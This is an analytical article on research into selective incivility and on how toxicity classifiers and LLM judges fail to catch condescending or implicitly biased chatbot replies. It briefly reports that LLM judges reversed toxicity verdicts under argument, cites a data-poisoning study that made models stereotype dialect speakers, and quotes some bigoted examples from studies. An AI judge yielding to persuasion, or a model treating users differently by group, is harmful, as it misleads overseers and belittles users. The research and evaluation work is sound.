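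These findings count against explaining women's experience mainly by men who disguise hostility as ordinary rudeness. They don't refute Cortina's theory, which doesn't require the offender and the target to belong to different groups. Women grow up with the same expectations as men about how women should behave, and can enforce them. An employer who watched only how men treat women would miss much of the problem.

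The personality findings rely on participants' ratings of their own assertiveness, and an assertive woman might be more willing to call a colleague's behaviour rude. To tell whether she is treated worse, researchers would need someone else's account of how her colleagues behave.

### What self-reports can distort

The same doubt applies to all these surveys. A score on the Workplace Incivility Scale depends on what colleagues did and on whether the respondent noticed it, took it as rude, remembered it and was willing to report it. If women and men, or minorities and white people, differ at any of these steps, the survey could show a false disparity or hide a real one.

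Groups probably differ somewhat in how much incivility they notice. People who have often experienced prejudice may watch for signs of it, and McCord and colleagues describe research suggesting that they set a lower threshold for calling something mistreatment. This can be rational. If missing a real warning is worse than taking offence at an innocent remark, it makes sense to accept some false alarms. If women and men each receive nine slights a year from colleagues, but women notice all of them and men notice only two in three, women will report nine and men six.

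The bias could also go the other way. People who experience slights all the time may stop noticing them, or see them as a normal part of the job. If women experience 12 slights and notice nine, while men experience nine and notice all of them, both groups will report nine.

McCord and colleagues argue that greater sensitivity is unlikely to explain their results. If women and minorities were simply quicker to see mistreatment, they should report more of every kind, but the differences for general mistreatment are small. Awareness of subtle mistreatment has also grown, which should have widened the gaps, but many have shrunk. The researchers call this reasoning speculative. It does seem to rule out a large, general difference in sensitivity, unless something else cancels it out. But a d of 0.06 is so small that a slight difference in noticing mistreatment could account for all of it or hide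 a gap several times as large. The race difference of 0.28 would be harder to explain this way.

Researchers can measure how readily people notice slights by showing everyone the same behaviour. In a study that Cortina and colleagues describe, participants judged written descriptions of ambiguous acts. People who were prone to anger were more likely to see the acts as uncivil, but so were people who were conscientious or had a generally positive mood. People who were more open to new experiences were less likely to see them that way. The same method could show how much of the gap between women's and men's survey reports of incivility comes from judging the same act differently.

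Personality has a stronger relationship with reported incivility than sex or race does. Yao and colleagues found that reported incivility had a correlation of 0.25 with a tendency to negative emotions and −0.26 with self-esteem. They interpret these figures through the theory of perpetrator predation, in which offenders choose people who seem unlikely to defend themselves or whom others dislike. But people prone to negative emotions may also take more remarks badly, and rude colleagues may lower a person's self-esteem. None of the studies measured how vulnerable offenders thought their targets were, so we can't tell from these correlations which explanation is right.

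The wording of the questions also matters. McCord and colleagues found larger race differences when people rated how severe mistreatment was than when they reported how often it happened. The differences were also larger when people were asked about others in their workplace than about themselves. The researchers suggest that members of minorities may be reluctant to describe themselves as victims. The Workplace Incivility Scale measures how often respondents themselves experienced incivility, so it may understate the race difference. However, when the questions are about others, several people can report the same incident, and some may answer from a general belief about their employer.

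Fear of the employer doesn't seem to explain why the differences are small. McCord and colleagues checked whether the differences were larger when researchers gave more assurances of confidentiality, and found no consistent effect.

One answer to these doubts is to record behaviour instead of asking about it, for instance by counting interruptions.

### The people who have left

Employers can survey only the people who still work for them. In Cortina's 2013 article, employees who experienced more incivility were also more likely to say they intended to leave. If they do leave, later surveys will miss the people who were treated worst.

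Suppose a company has 100 women and 100 men, and colleagues are regularly rude to 20 of the women and 10 of the men. Half of the targets in each group resign before the company runs a survey. Among those who remain, 10 of 90 women (11%) and 5 of 95 men (5%) are regular targets. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to about 6, even though no one has become less rude.

McCord and colleagues mention this as one reason why they may have missed larger differences. They also considered whether organisations that agree to surveys tend to be better employers. If so, the gaps should be smaller in studies of a single organisation, whose managers usually have to give permission, than in studies that recruit people from many workplaces. The race gap did not differ between the two kinds of study, and the sex gap was larger in single organisations, the opposite of what they expected.

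A low incivility score in a single survey of current staff may mean either that people are polite or that the targets have left. To learn how many people have left because of incivility, an employer could interview leavers, or survey new recruits early and follow them over time.

### What an average can hide

The average sex difference is 0.06, but McCord and colleagues estimate that the true difference lies between −0.14 and 0.27 in 80% of settings. If these differences follow a bell curve, men would report more incivility than women in about a third of settings. In the city government in Cortina's 2013 article, the difference was above this range, with a d of about 0.4. But the sample had only 369 participants, so the true figure there could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The women in that city may have been treated unusually badly, or the sample may have exaggerated a more ordinary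 difference.

Some of the variation fits the theory's claim that organisations can restrain biased employees or encourage them. *Towards Understanding Workplace Incivility* (2019) surveyed employees of government and non-profit organisations in Pakistan. Women reported more incivility than men, but the gap was smaller if their direct supervisor showed ethical leadership. Such supervisors may prevent biased rudeness, but women whose colleagues treat them well may also think better of their supervisors.

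A comparison of all women with all men can also hide differences among women. Zurbrügg and Miner surveyed 1,300 American law professors and found an average incivility score of 1.63 for women and 1.47 for men, a d of about 0.27. Lesbian, bisexual and other sexual minority women had the highest average, at 1.81, compared with 1.60 for heterosexual women. Sexual minority men had the lowest, at 1.42, slightly below heterosexual men. Sexual minorities as a whole did not differ significantly from heterosexuals, because the men's low scores partly offset the women's high ones. Only 23% of the professors contacted responded, so the exact averages may not hold for the profession.

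The term "racial minorities" covers even more variety. Most of the samples McCord and colleagues found compared white employees with everybody else. The two that compared Black and white employees' experience of incivility gave a d of 0.44, well above the 0.28 for all minorities, but included only 869 people. An employer with few Black staff could easily miss a difference of that size by combining them with groups that fare better.

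The military survey suggested that women of colour experience the most incivility, but it is less clear whether this is generally true. In that survey, the gap between women and men was 1.78 points among Black people and 0.88 among white people. McCord and colleagues found the opposite pattern across all kinds of mistreatment, with smaller sex differences in samples made up only of minorities than in mixed samples. Joseph and colleagues also found that studies disagreed about how race and gender combine. How Black women's treatment compares with that of other groups probably depends on the occupation and the workplace, but there are too few studies to show how.

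### Slights that the scale leaves out

The scale can also miss incivility that its questions don't cover. Joseph and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, mostly interview-based, of racially minoritised hospital workers. The workers described hostile tones of voice and colleagues who questioned their competence, which the scale more or less covers. But they also described being given the worst shifts, patients or tasks, and being refused training or leave.

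Joseph, Mir and colleagues (2026), in *Racially minoritised workers’ incivility experiences, and consequences within maternity settings*, interviewed 16 staff at two National Health Service hospitals in England. Eleven of them also kept a WhatsApp diary for eight weeks, so that they could describe incidents soon after they happened. One senior midwife described how a manager gave a complicated case to a midwife trained abroad, without any support. Another midwife, who is Black, felt that her superior judged her more harshly for a drug error than a white colleague would have been. An obstetric nurse changed her tone of voice so that people wouldn't think she was aggressive.

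All three accounts are plausible, and a manager could deny bias in the first two by pointing to staff shortages or the seriousness of the error. The study can't show whether white staff got fewer difficult cases or milder reprimands, because it had no comparison group of white British staff. But it does suggest which hospital records could help detect bias. Managers already keep rotas and files on errors, which could be used to check who gets the difficult cases and what happens after a mistake.

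The researchers also cite a comparison that does include white staff. At 89% of English hospital trusts in 2023, staff from Black and other ethnic minorities were more likely than white staff to be harassed, bullied or abused by colleagues. Harassment, bullying and abuse are more serious than incivility, so the figure doesn't test Cortina's theory directly, but it strongly suggests that race influences how hospital staff treat each other.

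### What is left of the theory?

In its modest form, Cortina's theory claims that some groups experience incivility more often than others, and the evidence for this is good enough to take seriously. Two meta-analyses found differences by sex and race in the direction the theory predicts. The average difference for women is so small that we can infer very little from it about any particular workplace, and the size of the difference for racial minorities is still uncertain.

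The surveys don't support the ambitious claim that prejudice has largely moved from open discrimination to everyday rudeness. People still report large differences in treatment that is explicitly about sex or race, and the sex difference in incivility showed no trend over the years. However, the data could hardly have shown such a shift, because most of it covers about 15 years, starting long after open discrimination became illegal.

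A small average difference would also appear if selective incivility were serious in a few workplaces and absent from the rest. If women and men experienced equal incivility in nine workplaces out of ten, and the d in the tenth were 0.6, the average would be 0.06. A woman in the tenth workplace would need a comparison of how her own colleagues treat women and men, because the national average would not reflect the difference there.

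## What does a toxicity screen measure?

A toxicity screen estimates how people would judge a text from its words alone. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to claim back a train fare, and it gives the belittling reply from the first example: "It's the travel form, as the staff handbook explains. You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously."

### One reply, step by step

A program sends this text to the Perspective API and names the attribute it wants scored. Besides toxicity, the API can score severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) compared five of Perspective's scores on German tweets and found a median correlation of 0.85, so they seem to measure largely the same thing.

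A classifier, a model trained to sort texts, then turns the words into a number. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that processes text as a string of bytes, the codes computers use to store characters. During training, it learns which short runs of bytes to treat as units, so it is less likely than a model with a fixed vocabulary to misclassify text with odd spellings or emojis. It returns a single value between 0 and 1.

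Suppose the train fare reply scores 0.12 (an invented figure). The program compares this score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the software on a news site warns the commenter and rejects the comment, according to The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*. Coral's default threshold is 0.8, so our reply passes easily.

A toxicity score may not reflect the whole text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, about 80 words, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. Chatbot replies are often several times longer, so a condescending remark in the last paragraph would not have affected the score unless the program submitting the reply had first split it into pieces.

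The classifier learned from human judgements how to score texts. Between three and ten paid raters read each comment and mark whether it is toxic, according to the official explanation reproduced in the documentation of ModsysML, a software tool that connects to Perspective. The label is the share who say yes, so if six out of ten do, it is 0.6. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs come close to these labels. Lees and colleagues used 38 million records, mostly in English, from texts that Perspective's users had sent in.

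### What does a score of 0.3 mean?

If a toxicity classifier reproduced its labels perfectly, a score of 0.3 would mean that three readers in ten find the text toxic. The score doesn't measure how rude the text is, so a mildly rude remark would get 1.0 if every rater marked it as toxic, the same as a vicious insult.

Raters agree about vicious insults and disagree about slights. Some will hear "obviously" as a put-down, while others will think the writer was in a hurry. The remark then gets a low label because it has a credible innocent explanation, so deniability lowers the score. Small panels make this worse. If three people in ten would find a remark condescending, the chance that none of three raters does is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about a third of such remarks would enter the training data with a label of 0.

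Toxicity labels also depend on who the raters are. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. If these groups are a small minority of the raters, a label that averages everyone's ratings will give theirs little weight, whether they are oversensitive or better informed.

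The same number can also mean that the classifier is unsure. Perspective's documentation says this of scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and suggests that publishers with enough staff review those comments by hand. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.3 whether three in ten readers would call the comment toxic or whether the classifier has seen few texts of this kind.

Researchers disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, interpret it as one because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made this adjustment using a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike real conversation.

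An engineer shouldn't read a score of 0.3 as "30% likely to be toxic" without knowing how common toxic text is, because this makes a large difference. In a collection that is half toxic, a score of 0.3 means odds of 30 to 70 that the text is toxic. But only 8% of the 1.8 million human-labeled online comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) were toxic, which is odds of 8 to 92. Multiplying the two gives odds of (30/70) × (8/92) ≈ 0.037, or a probability of about 3.6%. Even a score of 0.8 would mean only about 26%. If one chatbot reply in a thousand were toxic, a reply that scored 0.3 would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being toxic. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that toxic texts look much the same in each setting, and that harmless texts do too.

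### If the definition covers rudeness, where does it get lost?

The train fare reply meets the rudeness part of Perspective's definition of toxicity, but it may not be likely to make someone leave the discussion, since the user still needs the form. (The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful anyway, as Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.) But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions were broader than the published definition and let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. So neither the definition nor the instructions exclude incivility.

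The training data are a more likely cause. The comments came from places like Wikipedia's discussion pages and the *New York Times* website, where strangers argue. Borkan and colleagues' raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". A rater who has just read many open insults will probably not choose "Toxic" for a sentence about receipts. The comments also don't look much like a chatbot's replies, which are grammatical, helpful and nearly always polite on the surface.

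Gehman and colleagues' checks suggest that Perspective does worse on machine-written text. Three of them judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. For 100 texts by the language model GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65. The samples are small, and because they contain mostly overt material, agreement about slights could be lower still. Hartmann and colleagues report a test closer to incivility, using tweets by members of the US Congress. At its best threshold, Perspective scored an F1 of only 0.33 against human coders, where a perfect classifier would score 1. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right.

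Thresholds remove much of what is left. Perspective's documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists studying harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers filtering toxic text out of their data. An engineer could set the threshold at 0.1 to catch the train fare reply, but the documentation warns that low thresholds increase bias. Perspective has tended to give higher scores to harmless comments that contain words like "gay", "Muslim" or "woman", because these words often appear in abusive comments. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A threshold of 0.1 might catch some condescension, but it would also flag many people's comments because they mention their identity.

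In principle, the data and the threshold can both be fixed. Jigsaw could have hired raters to label polite condescension, and experiments on implicit derogation can test whether that works. Scoring each comment in isolation is a different kind of problem. According to Perspective's documentation, to protect privacy, the models look only at individual comments and aren't intended to detect anything about the person who wrote them. Programs could send the surrounding conversation in a separate field, but this didn't change the toxicity score.

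*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to take into account who is speaking, who is the target and what was said before. This would help with "Your English is very good", which is a slight only to some recipients. It would help much less with the receipts example, because input identifying the user as a woman still wouldn't include what the chatbot had told men.

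Ignoring the recipient may even make a screen better for comparing groups, because the same words then get the same score whichever group receives them. If a screen scored "obviously" as ruder when the recipient was a woman, replies to women would get higher scores even if a chatbot treated everybody identically.

Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw did compare scores between groups, but the groups were those mentioned in the comments. They tested two versions of the classifier on simple sentences that contained identity terms. In the later version, harmless sentences with the word "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences about 82% of the time, but almost all of them still scored below the toxic sentences. A well-chosen threshold would therefore have flagged almost none of them and hidden the shift. The researchers found it only by comparing whole sets of scores. The same calculation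 would work on chatbot replies grouped by who received them.

### RealToxicityPrompts

For several years, the best-known test of toxicity in language models was RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020). It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and splits each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which the language model continues with up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The model does this 25 times for each prompt because its output is partly random, and Perspective scores every continuation.

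Two numbers summarise the results. Write s(y) for Perspective's score of a text y, yᵢⱼ for the jth continuation of prompt i, and N for the number of prompts. Then:

- expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ)
- toxicity probability = (1/N) × (the number of prompts i for which maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5)

Expected maximum toxicity is the average, across prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5. For example, two prompts with three continuations each might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second. The expected maximum toxicity would then be (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45, and the toxicity probability would be 1/2.

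The five models that Gehman and colleagues tested did badly, even on prompts that weren't toxic themselves. For those prompts, the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, ranged from 0.44 for a model set to write like Wikipedia to 0.60 for GPT-1. GPT-3, then the largest, had 0.50. If every prompt carried the same risk, only 2.7% of continuations, not half, would have to be toxic to produce that figure, since the chance of getting 25 nontoxic continuations would be 0.973^25, or about 0.5. That is still too many for a commercial product. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model and tested it with a version of this method, described even one toxic suggestion in 100 as likely to be very problematic.

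Neither formula has a term for who is addressed. That made sense in 2020, because the test imitated autocomplete systems, and a model that finishes half a sentence from a web page isn't addressing anyone in particular.

Adapting the test to chatbots would require a different way of summarizing scores, as well as adding a user to each prompt. Suppose a chatbot sends 25 replies to women and 25 to men. Ten of the replies to women are belittling and score 0.2, compared with one of the replies to men, and all the others score 0.02. Expected maximum toxicity is the same for both groups because the worst score is 0.2 in each. Taking the maximum is useful to an engineer worried about a single appalling output, but it ignores how often mild rudeness occurs.

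Tests like this seem to detect text that is offensive in itself, not only slurs, though they give too much weight to particular words. In one experiment, Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity, slurs and swearwords. If Perspective detected only such words, the toxicity probability should have dropped close to zero. It fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 for harmless prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 for toxic ones. The list no doubt missed some offensive words, but Perspective evidently also detected hostile or crude text without the usual vocabulary.

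RealToxicityPrompts also depended on a classifier that kept changing. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. A developer could therefore have appeared to make a model less toxic merely by testing it later. This drift would distort a comparison between replies to women and men less if the same version scored both sets on the same day.

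### What replaces Perspective?

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and doesn't name a successor, though it mentions "various tools" that Perspective inspired. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare new tools with Perspective.

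One alternative is Detoxify, a free, downloadable classifier. Its makers trained it on Jigsaw's public data, so it classifies much the same things as toxic. They warn in its documentation that it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It could well flag a friendly "damn, good question" but not the remark about the receipt.

Moderation classifiers from AI companies sort text into kinds of harm instead of giving one general score for rudeness. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, with separate categories for some of the worst forms, such as threats. Harassment is the closest category to our reply, but a put-down about a receipt isn't harassment in any ordinary sense. It isn't hate either, because it doesn't mention a group. On paper, these categories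 cover less incivility than Perspective's definition did. A company that switches from Perspective to OpenAI's service may detect threats better but lose the only category that included plain rudeness.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are more flexible. These language models read a written policy together with the text and decide whether the text breaks it. Their standard policies concern serious harms such as hate speech, but an engineer could extend them to condescension by writing a rule against talking down to users, with examples. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the policy. Two companies could therefore both report that 1% of their replies are condescending while using quite different definitions.

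Many developers now ask a general language model to judge toxicity instead of using a specialised classifier. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the Discourse forum software, one participant says customers already use a language model feature that can do everything Perspective does and adapt to each community's standards. Another replies that an older Gemini model wasn't good enough for his forum.

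A model used as a judge can read the whole conversation and a description of local norms, which removes some of Perspective's limits. But its verdicts aren't fully stable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on tasks that included toxicity, using texts chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. On average, between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the request, added a random string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. Arguing with the judge had a much larger effect. The models reversed about 25% of their yes-or-no verdicts on toxicity when told that independent reviewers disagreed, and 69% when another language model spent ten turns trying to persuade them to change their verdicts.

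Random changes of verdict matter less when comparing groups than when judging a single reply. Suppose 15% of the replies to women and 10% of those to men are condescending, and the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong at random. It will flag 18.5% of the replies to women and 14% of those to men. Both rates are too high, but the gap has only shrunk from 5 points to 4.5. A woman who complains about a single reply could still have her complaint wrongly rejected, especially if the chatbot's developer gets to argue with the judge.

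### What developers test now

AI developers publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the standard safety tests cover requests within areas of the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

The tests of harmful requests are the most likely to cover hateful content, which the usage policy forbids. They start with a user's request, such as one for an insulting text about immigrants, and check how the model responds. A question about a train fare isn't harmful, so these tests wouldn't include it. Anthropic also tests harmless requests, but the result it summarises is how often the model wrongly refuses them. A model that answered every harmless question impatiently would do well on both kinds of test.

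Another of Anthropic's system cards lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and election integrity. The second tests for stereotypes by giving the model short stories about people from different social groups and asking questions that the stories don't always answer. For example, if Maria and John both apply for a job in accounts, who is bad at maths? The right answer is that we can't tell, and a model that keeps choosing Maria is relying on a stereotype. None of this involves slurs, so the test also counts against the claim that developers test only for offensive words. But it tests how a model judges characters in stories, not how it treats users, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be short with a user called Maria.

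The even-handedness test comes closest to what detecting selective incivility requires, because it compares two replies. The model receives a pair of requests from opposing political positions, and another model grades the two responses together. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". AINews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness* adds that an imbalance can show in word choice, tone or level of detail. Any one of these could be innocent in a single reply, but comparing the pair would reveal if Claude had written three detailed paragraphs for one side and two grudging sentences for the other.

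The test can detect some differences between users, since somebody who asks for the best case for lower taxes may well favour them. But the requests differ in content, and the test doesn't cover sex or race. None of these three bias tests compares the tone of the answers that different kinds of people get when they ask the same question.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts alongside Claude. The largest gap concerned replies by Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Answering a colleague pleasantly without helping is, similarly, one of the more deniable ways to be uncivil in an office. A test of whether chatbots are uncivil to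 some users would need a grader that checks whether each reply helps, as well as its tone. The test's prompts would be simpler than Anthropic's, because both users could ask the same question about the same train fare.

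## Can a classifier recognise a slight that contains no slur?

A grader that checks how a chatbot treats its users would have to recognise disrespect in sentences with no rude words, and older toxicity screens do this badly. One of them, Perspective, gave a toxicity score of 0.1 out of 1 to a racist joke that a bench, unlike an African, can support a family. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, cite the joke as an example of veiled toxicity, their term for offensive text that existing screens fail to detect.

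### Ordinary words, low scores

Han and Tsvetkov started from 45,000 social media posts that crowd workers had rated for offensiveness. From those that most raters considered offensive to some social group, they kept about 3,000 with the lowest Perspective scores. These posts averaged 0.17, the same as random posts on Reddit. They then trained a classifier to reproduce Perspective's classifications. On new posts, this classifier recognised 97.2% of the overtly offensive ones but only 1.2% of the veiled ones.

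That 1.2% doesn't measure how much implicit derogation Perspective misses in general, because the researchers chose these posts for their low scores. The more informative result is that the collection held about as many veiled offences as offensive posts that scored above 0.8.

Language models also write text of this kind. In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) had eight models continue a conversation between two colleagues about a job applicant. In half the conversations, the colleagues were white and the applicant was Black. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins, who rank at the top of India's caste hierarchy, and the applicant was a Dalit, from the group at the bottom. The opening lines mentioned the applicant's group but didn't ask for anything hostile. The job was software developer, doctor, nurse or teacher. Each model wrote 30 conversations for every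 combination of job and group, which made 1,920 across the eight models.

The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, such as describing the applicant's group as incompetent, immoral or a threat, or rejecting the applicant for belonging to it. They found at least one of these harms in 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race. Most of Perspective's scores were below 0.3, and Detoxify's were close to zero. A third tool, which rates politeness, classed the conversations as moderately to very polite.

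GPT-4-Turbo produced almost no harmful conversations, and GPT-3.5 produced none about race. The other six models, whose weights anyone can download, must therefore have produced harm in nearly two thirds of their conversations about race. But GPT-4-Turbo also labelled all the conversations, including its own. All eight models are several generations old, so these rates don't apply to current ones.

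Many of the examples are not subtle. In one, a colleague says "Ah, we don't want to hire any more Dalits. They are not reliable." That remark has no credible innocent explanation. The low scores show that the screens missed implicit derogation, even when it stated the prejudice outright, because each word was ordinary. They are weaker evidence about deniable slights. A line about a Black applicant who "might have trouble communicating" with a mostly white team comes closer to a deniable slight, since a manager could pass it off as concern about teamwork.

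A model's replies to users can also contain stereotypes and still get a low toxicity score. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested models they had altered to stereotype people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Some of the altered models had low Detoxify scores, although GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found racial stereotypes in their replies. Others had much higher scores, so a screen might well have caught them. GPT-4o was choosing from a list of ten stereotypes, which may have made it more likely to find one.

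### Training on insinuation

A screen learns from labelled examples, so the obvious remedy is to train it on examples of implicit derogation. These are hard to collect because researchers can find overt abuse by searching for slurs, but implicit derogation has no equivalent keywords.

*Latent Hatred* (2021) introduced the Implicit Hate Corpus, whose creators searched for speakers instead of words. They collected tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups and filtered out most of the openly abusive ones. The remaining hateful tweets include stereotypes, veiled threats, sarcasm and grievances such as "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." Only about 3% of them contain a swearword. Deniability is part of the point, since coded language lets extremists rally supporters and still disown what they meant. The best classifier trained on the corpus had an F1 of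 0.70 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets, compared with 0.55 for Perspective. (A perfect classifier would have an F1 of 1.)

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write its examples. Half of the statements are toxic and half harmless, with roughly equal numbers of each for every group. This balance is meant to stop a classifier from treating the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity, as Perspective tended to do. In one earlier collection, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic.

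The researchers tested the new data using AUC, the chance that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on ToxiGen raised the AUC of an existing classifier, HateBERT, from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test statements. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, which people wrote, the same training raised it only from 0.60 to 0.67. HateBERT had evidently learned a good deal about the insinuations in GPT-3's text and much less about insinuation in general. Some of the labels it learned from were also wrong. The researchers labelled each statement by the kind of example they had shown GPT-3, and in a small check, people judged only 68% of the statements labelled toxic to be toxic.

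Han and Tsvetkov tried a less demanding method, repairing the labels in existing data. Their training set had 8,000 harmless posts and 2,000 veiled offences labelled "harmless", as Perspective would have labelled them. They took 100 other veiled offences that they knew the classifier missed and calculated which training examples had contributed most to those mistakes, expecting many of these examples to be mislabelled offences. Of the 2,000 most influential examples, 961 were mislabelled offences, compared with about 400 in a random selection of the same size.

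| What the researchers did to the labels | Veiled offences recognised | Harmless posts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Corrected the 961 offences they had found | 37.5% | 97.6% |
| Relabelled all 2,000 influential examples as offensive | 51.1% | 87.6% |
| Corrected every label in the training set | 76.0% | 94.8% |

Relabelling all 2,000 examples requires no human checking, but more than half were harmless, so the classifier learned to flag a lot of harmless text. When every label was correct, it recognised three quarters of the veiled offences. This is strong evidence that much of the failure to recognise them comes from the training data. But the test posts came from the same collection as the training posts, and the ToxiGen results suggest that the classifier would perform worse on text from elsewhere.

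### Microaggressions and condescension

Unlike the joke about the bench, microaggressions are often deniable as well as implicit. Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, collected accounts from a website where people describe microaggressions they have experienced. Perspective scored "For a female, you've got backbone" at 0.12 and "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" at 0.07. The researchers trained a classifier to sort the accounts into four types, such as remarks that attribute a stereotype to someone and remarks that deny the person's experience. Its F1 was 0.44. All of the accounts described microaggressions, so the classifier didn't have to decide whether a remark was one.

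*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a far higher figure, an accuracy of 95.4%, but for a different task. Its classifier separated 2,000 racist microaggressions from 1,264 posts in which Black users described suffering one. Always answering "microaggression" would have been right 61% of the time. The result doesn't show that the classifier can tell a microaggression from small talk. The task is still useful, because a woman who writes that a stranger called her "too pretty for a Black girl" repeats the offending words, and screens often flag such posts. The paper cites reports of Black users losing access to their accounts for hours or days after discussing racism.

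Research on condescension comes closest to studying group-neutral slights, because a condescending sentence need not mention a group. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) collects Reddit exchanges in which a reply quotes part of a comment and refers to condescension. Crowd workers labelled each exchange as condescending or not. The material is realistic, but it includes only slights that somebody objected to in public, so it would miss one so deniable that its target said nothing.

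Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, studied news articles about vulnerable people, such as refugees and homeless or disabled people. The articles' writers usually mean well, as in "They also have the right to love", which presents a right as something for the writer to grant. But this condescension is about a group and addressed to readers outside it, so a classifier trained to spot it may not recognise condescension addressed directly to its target, such as "You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously."

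*PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the best scores on both collections, using a language model trained specially to detect condescension. GPT-4, without that training, had an F1 of only 0.54 on the news paragraphs and 0.61 on the Reddit exchanges. The specialised model's 0.89 on Reddit may overstate its ability, because it read each comment together with the reply, and a reply such as "that's condescending" would make the comment easy to classify.

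The table below compares the collections. It shows agreement between raters as kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The first row uses a related measure instead.

| Source | Texts | Agreement between raters | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | 22,584 tweets | 0.62 | F1 0.70 |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 groups | 0.46 | AUC 0.96 on their own test, 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus |
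| Breitfeller and colleagues | 2,934 accounts of microaggressions | 0.46 (on the type) | F1 0.44 (for the type) |
| Wang and Potts | 4,992 labelled Reddit exchanges | 0.59 | F1 0.89, with the reply visible |
| Pérez-Almendros and colleagues | 10,637 news paragraphs, 995 of them patronising | 0.41 | F1 0.81 |

### Language models as judges

A general language model needs only instructions, not special training data. GPT-4's poor results on condescension suggest that a definition alone wasn't enough in 2024, but more careful instructions helped. Dammu and colleagues tried 31 versions of their prompt and kept the one that agreed best with three experts on 100 conversations. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo was right between 76% and 93% of the time, depending on which of seven kinds of harm it was looking for. It was least accurate on disparagement (belittling the applicant's group), which is the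 kind closest to a slight. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers used the same 100 conversations to choose the prompt and to measure its accuracy.

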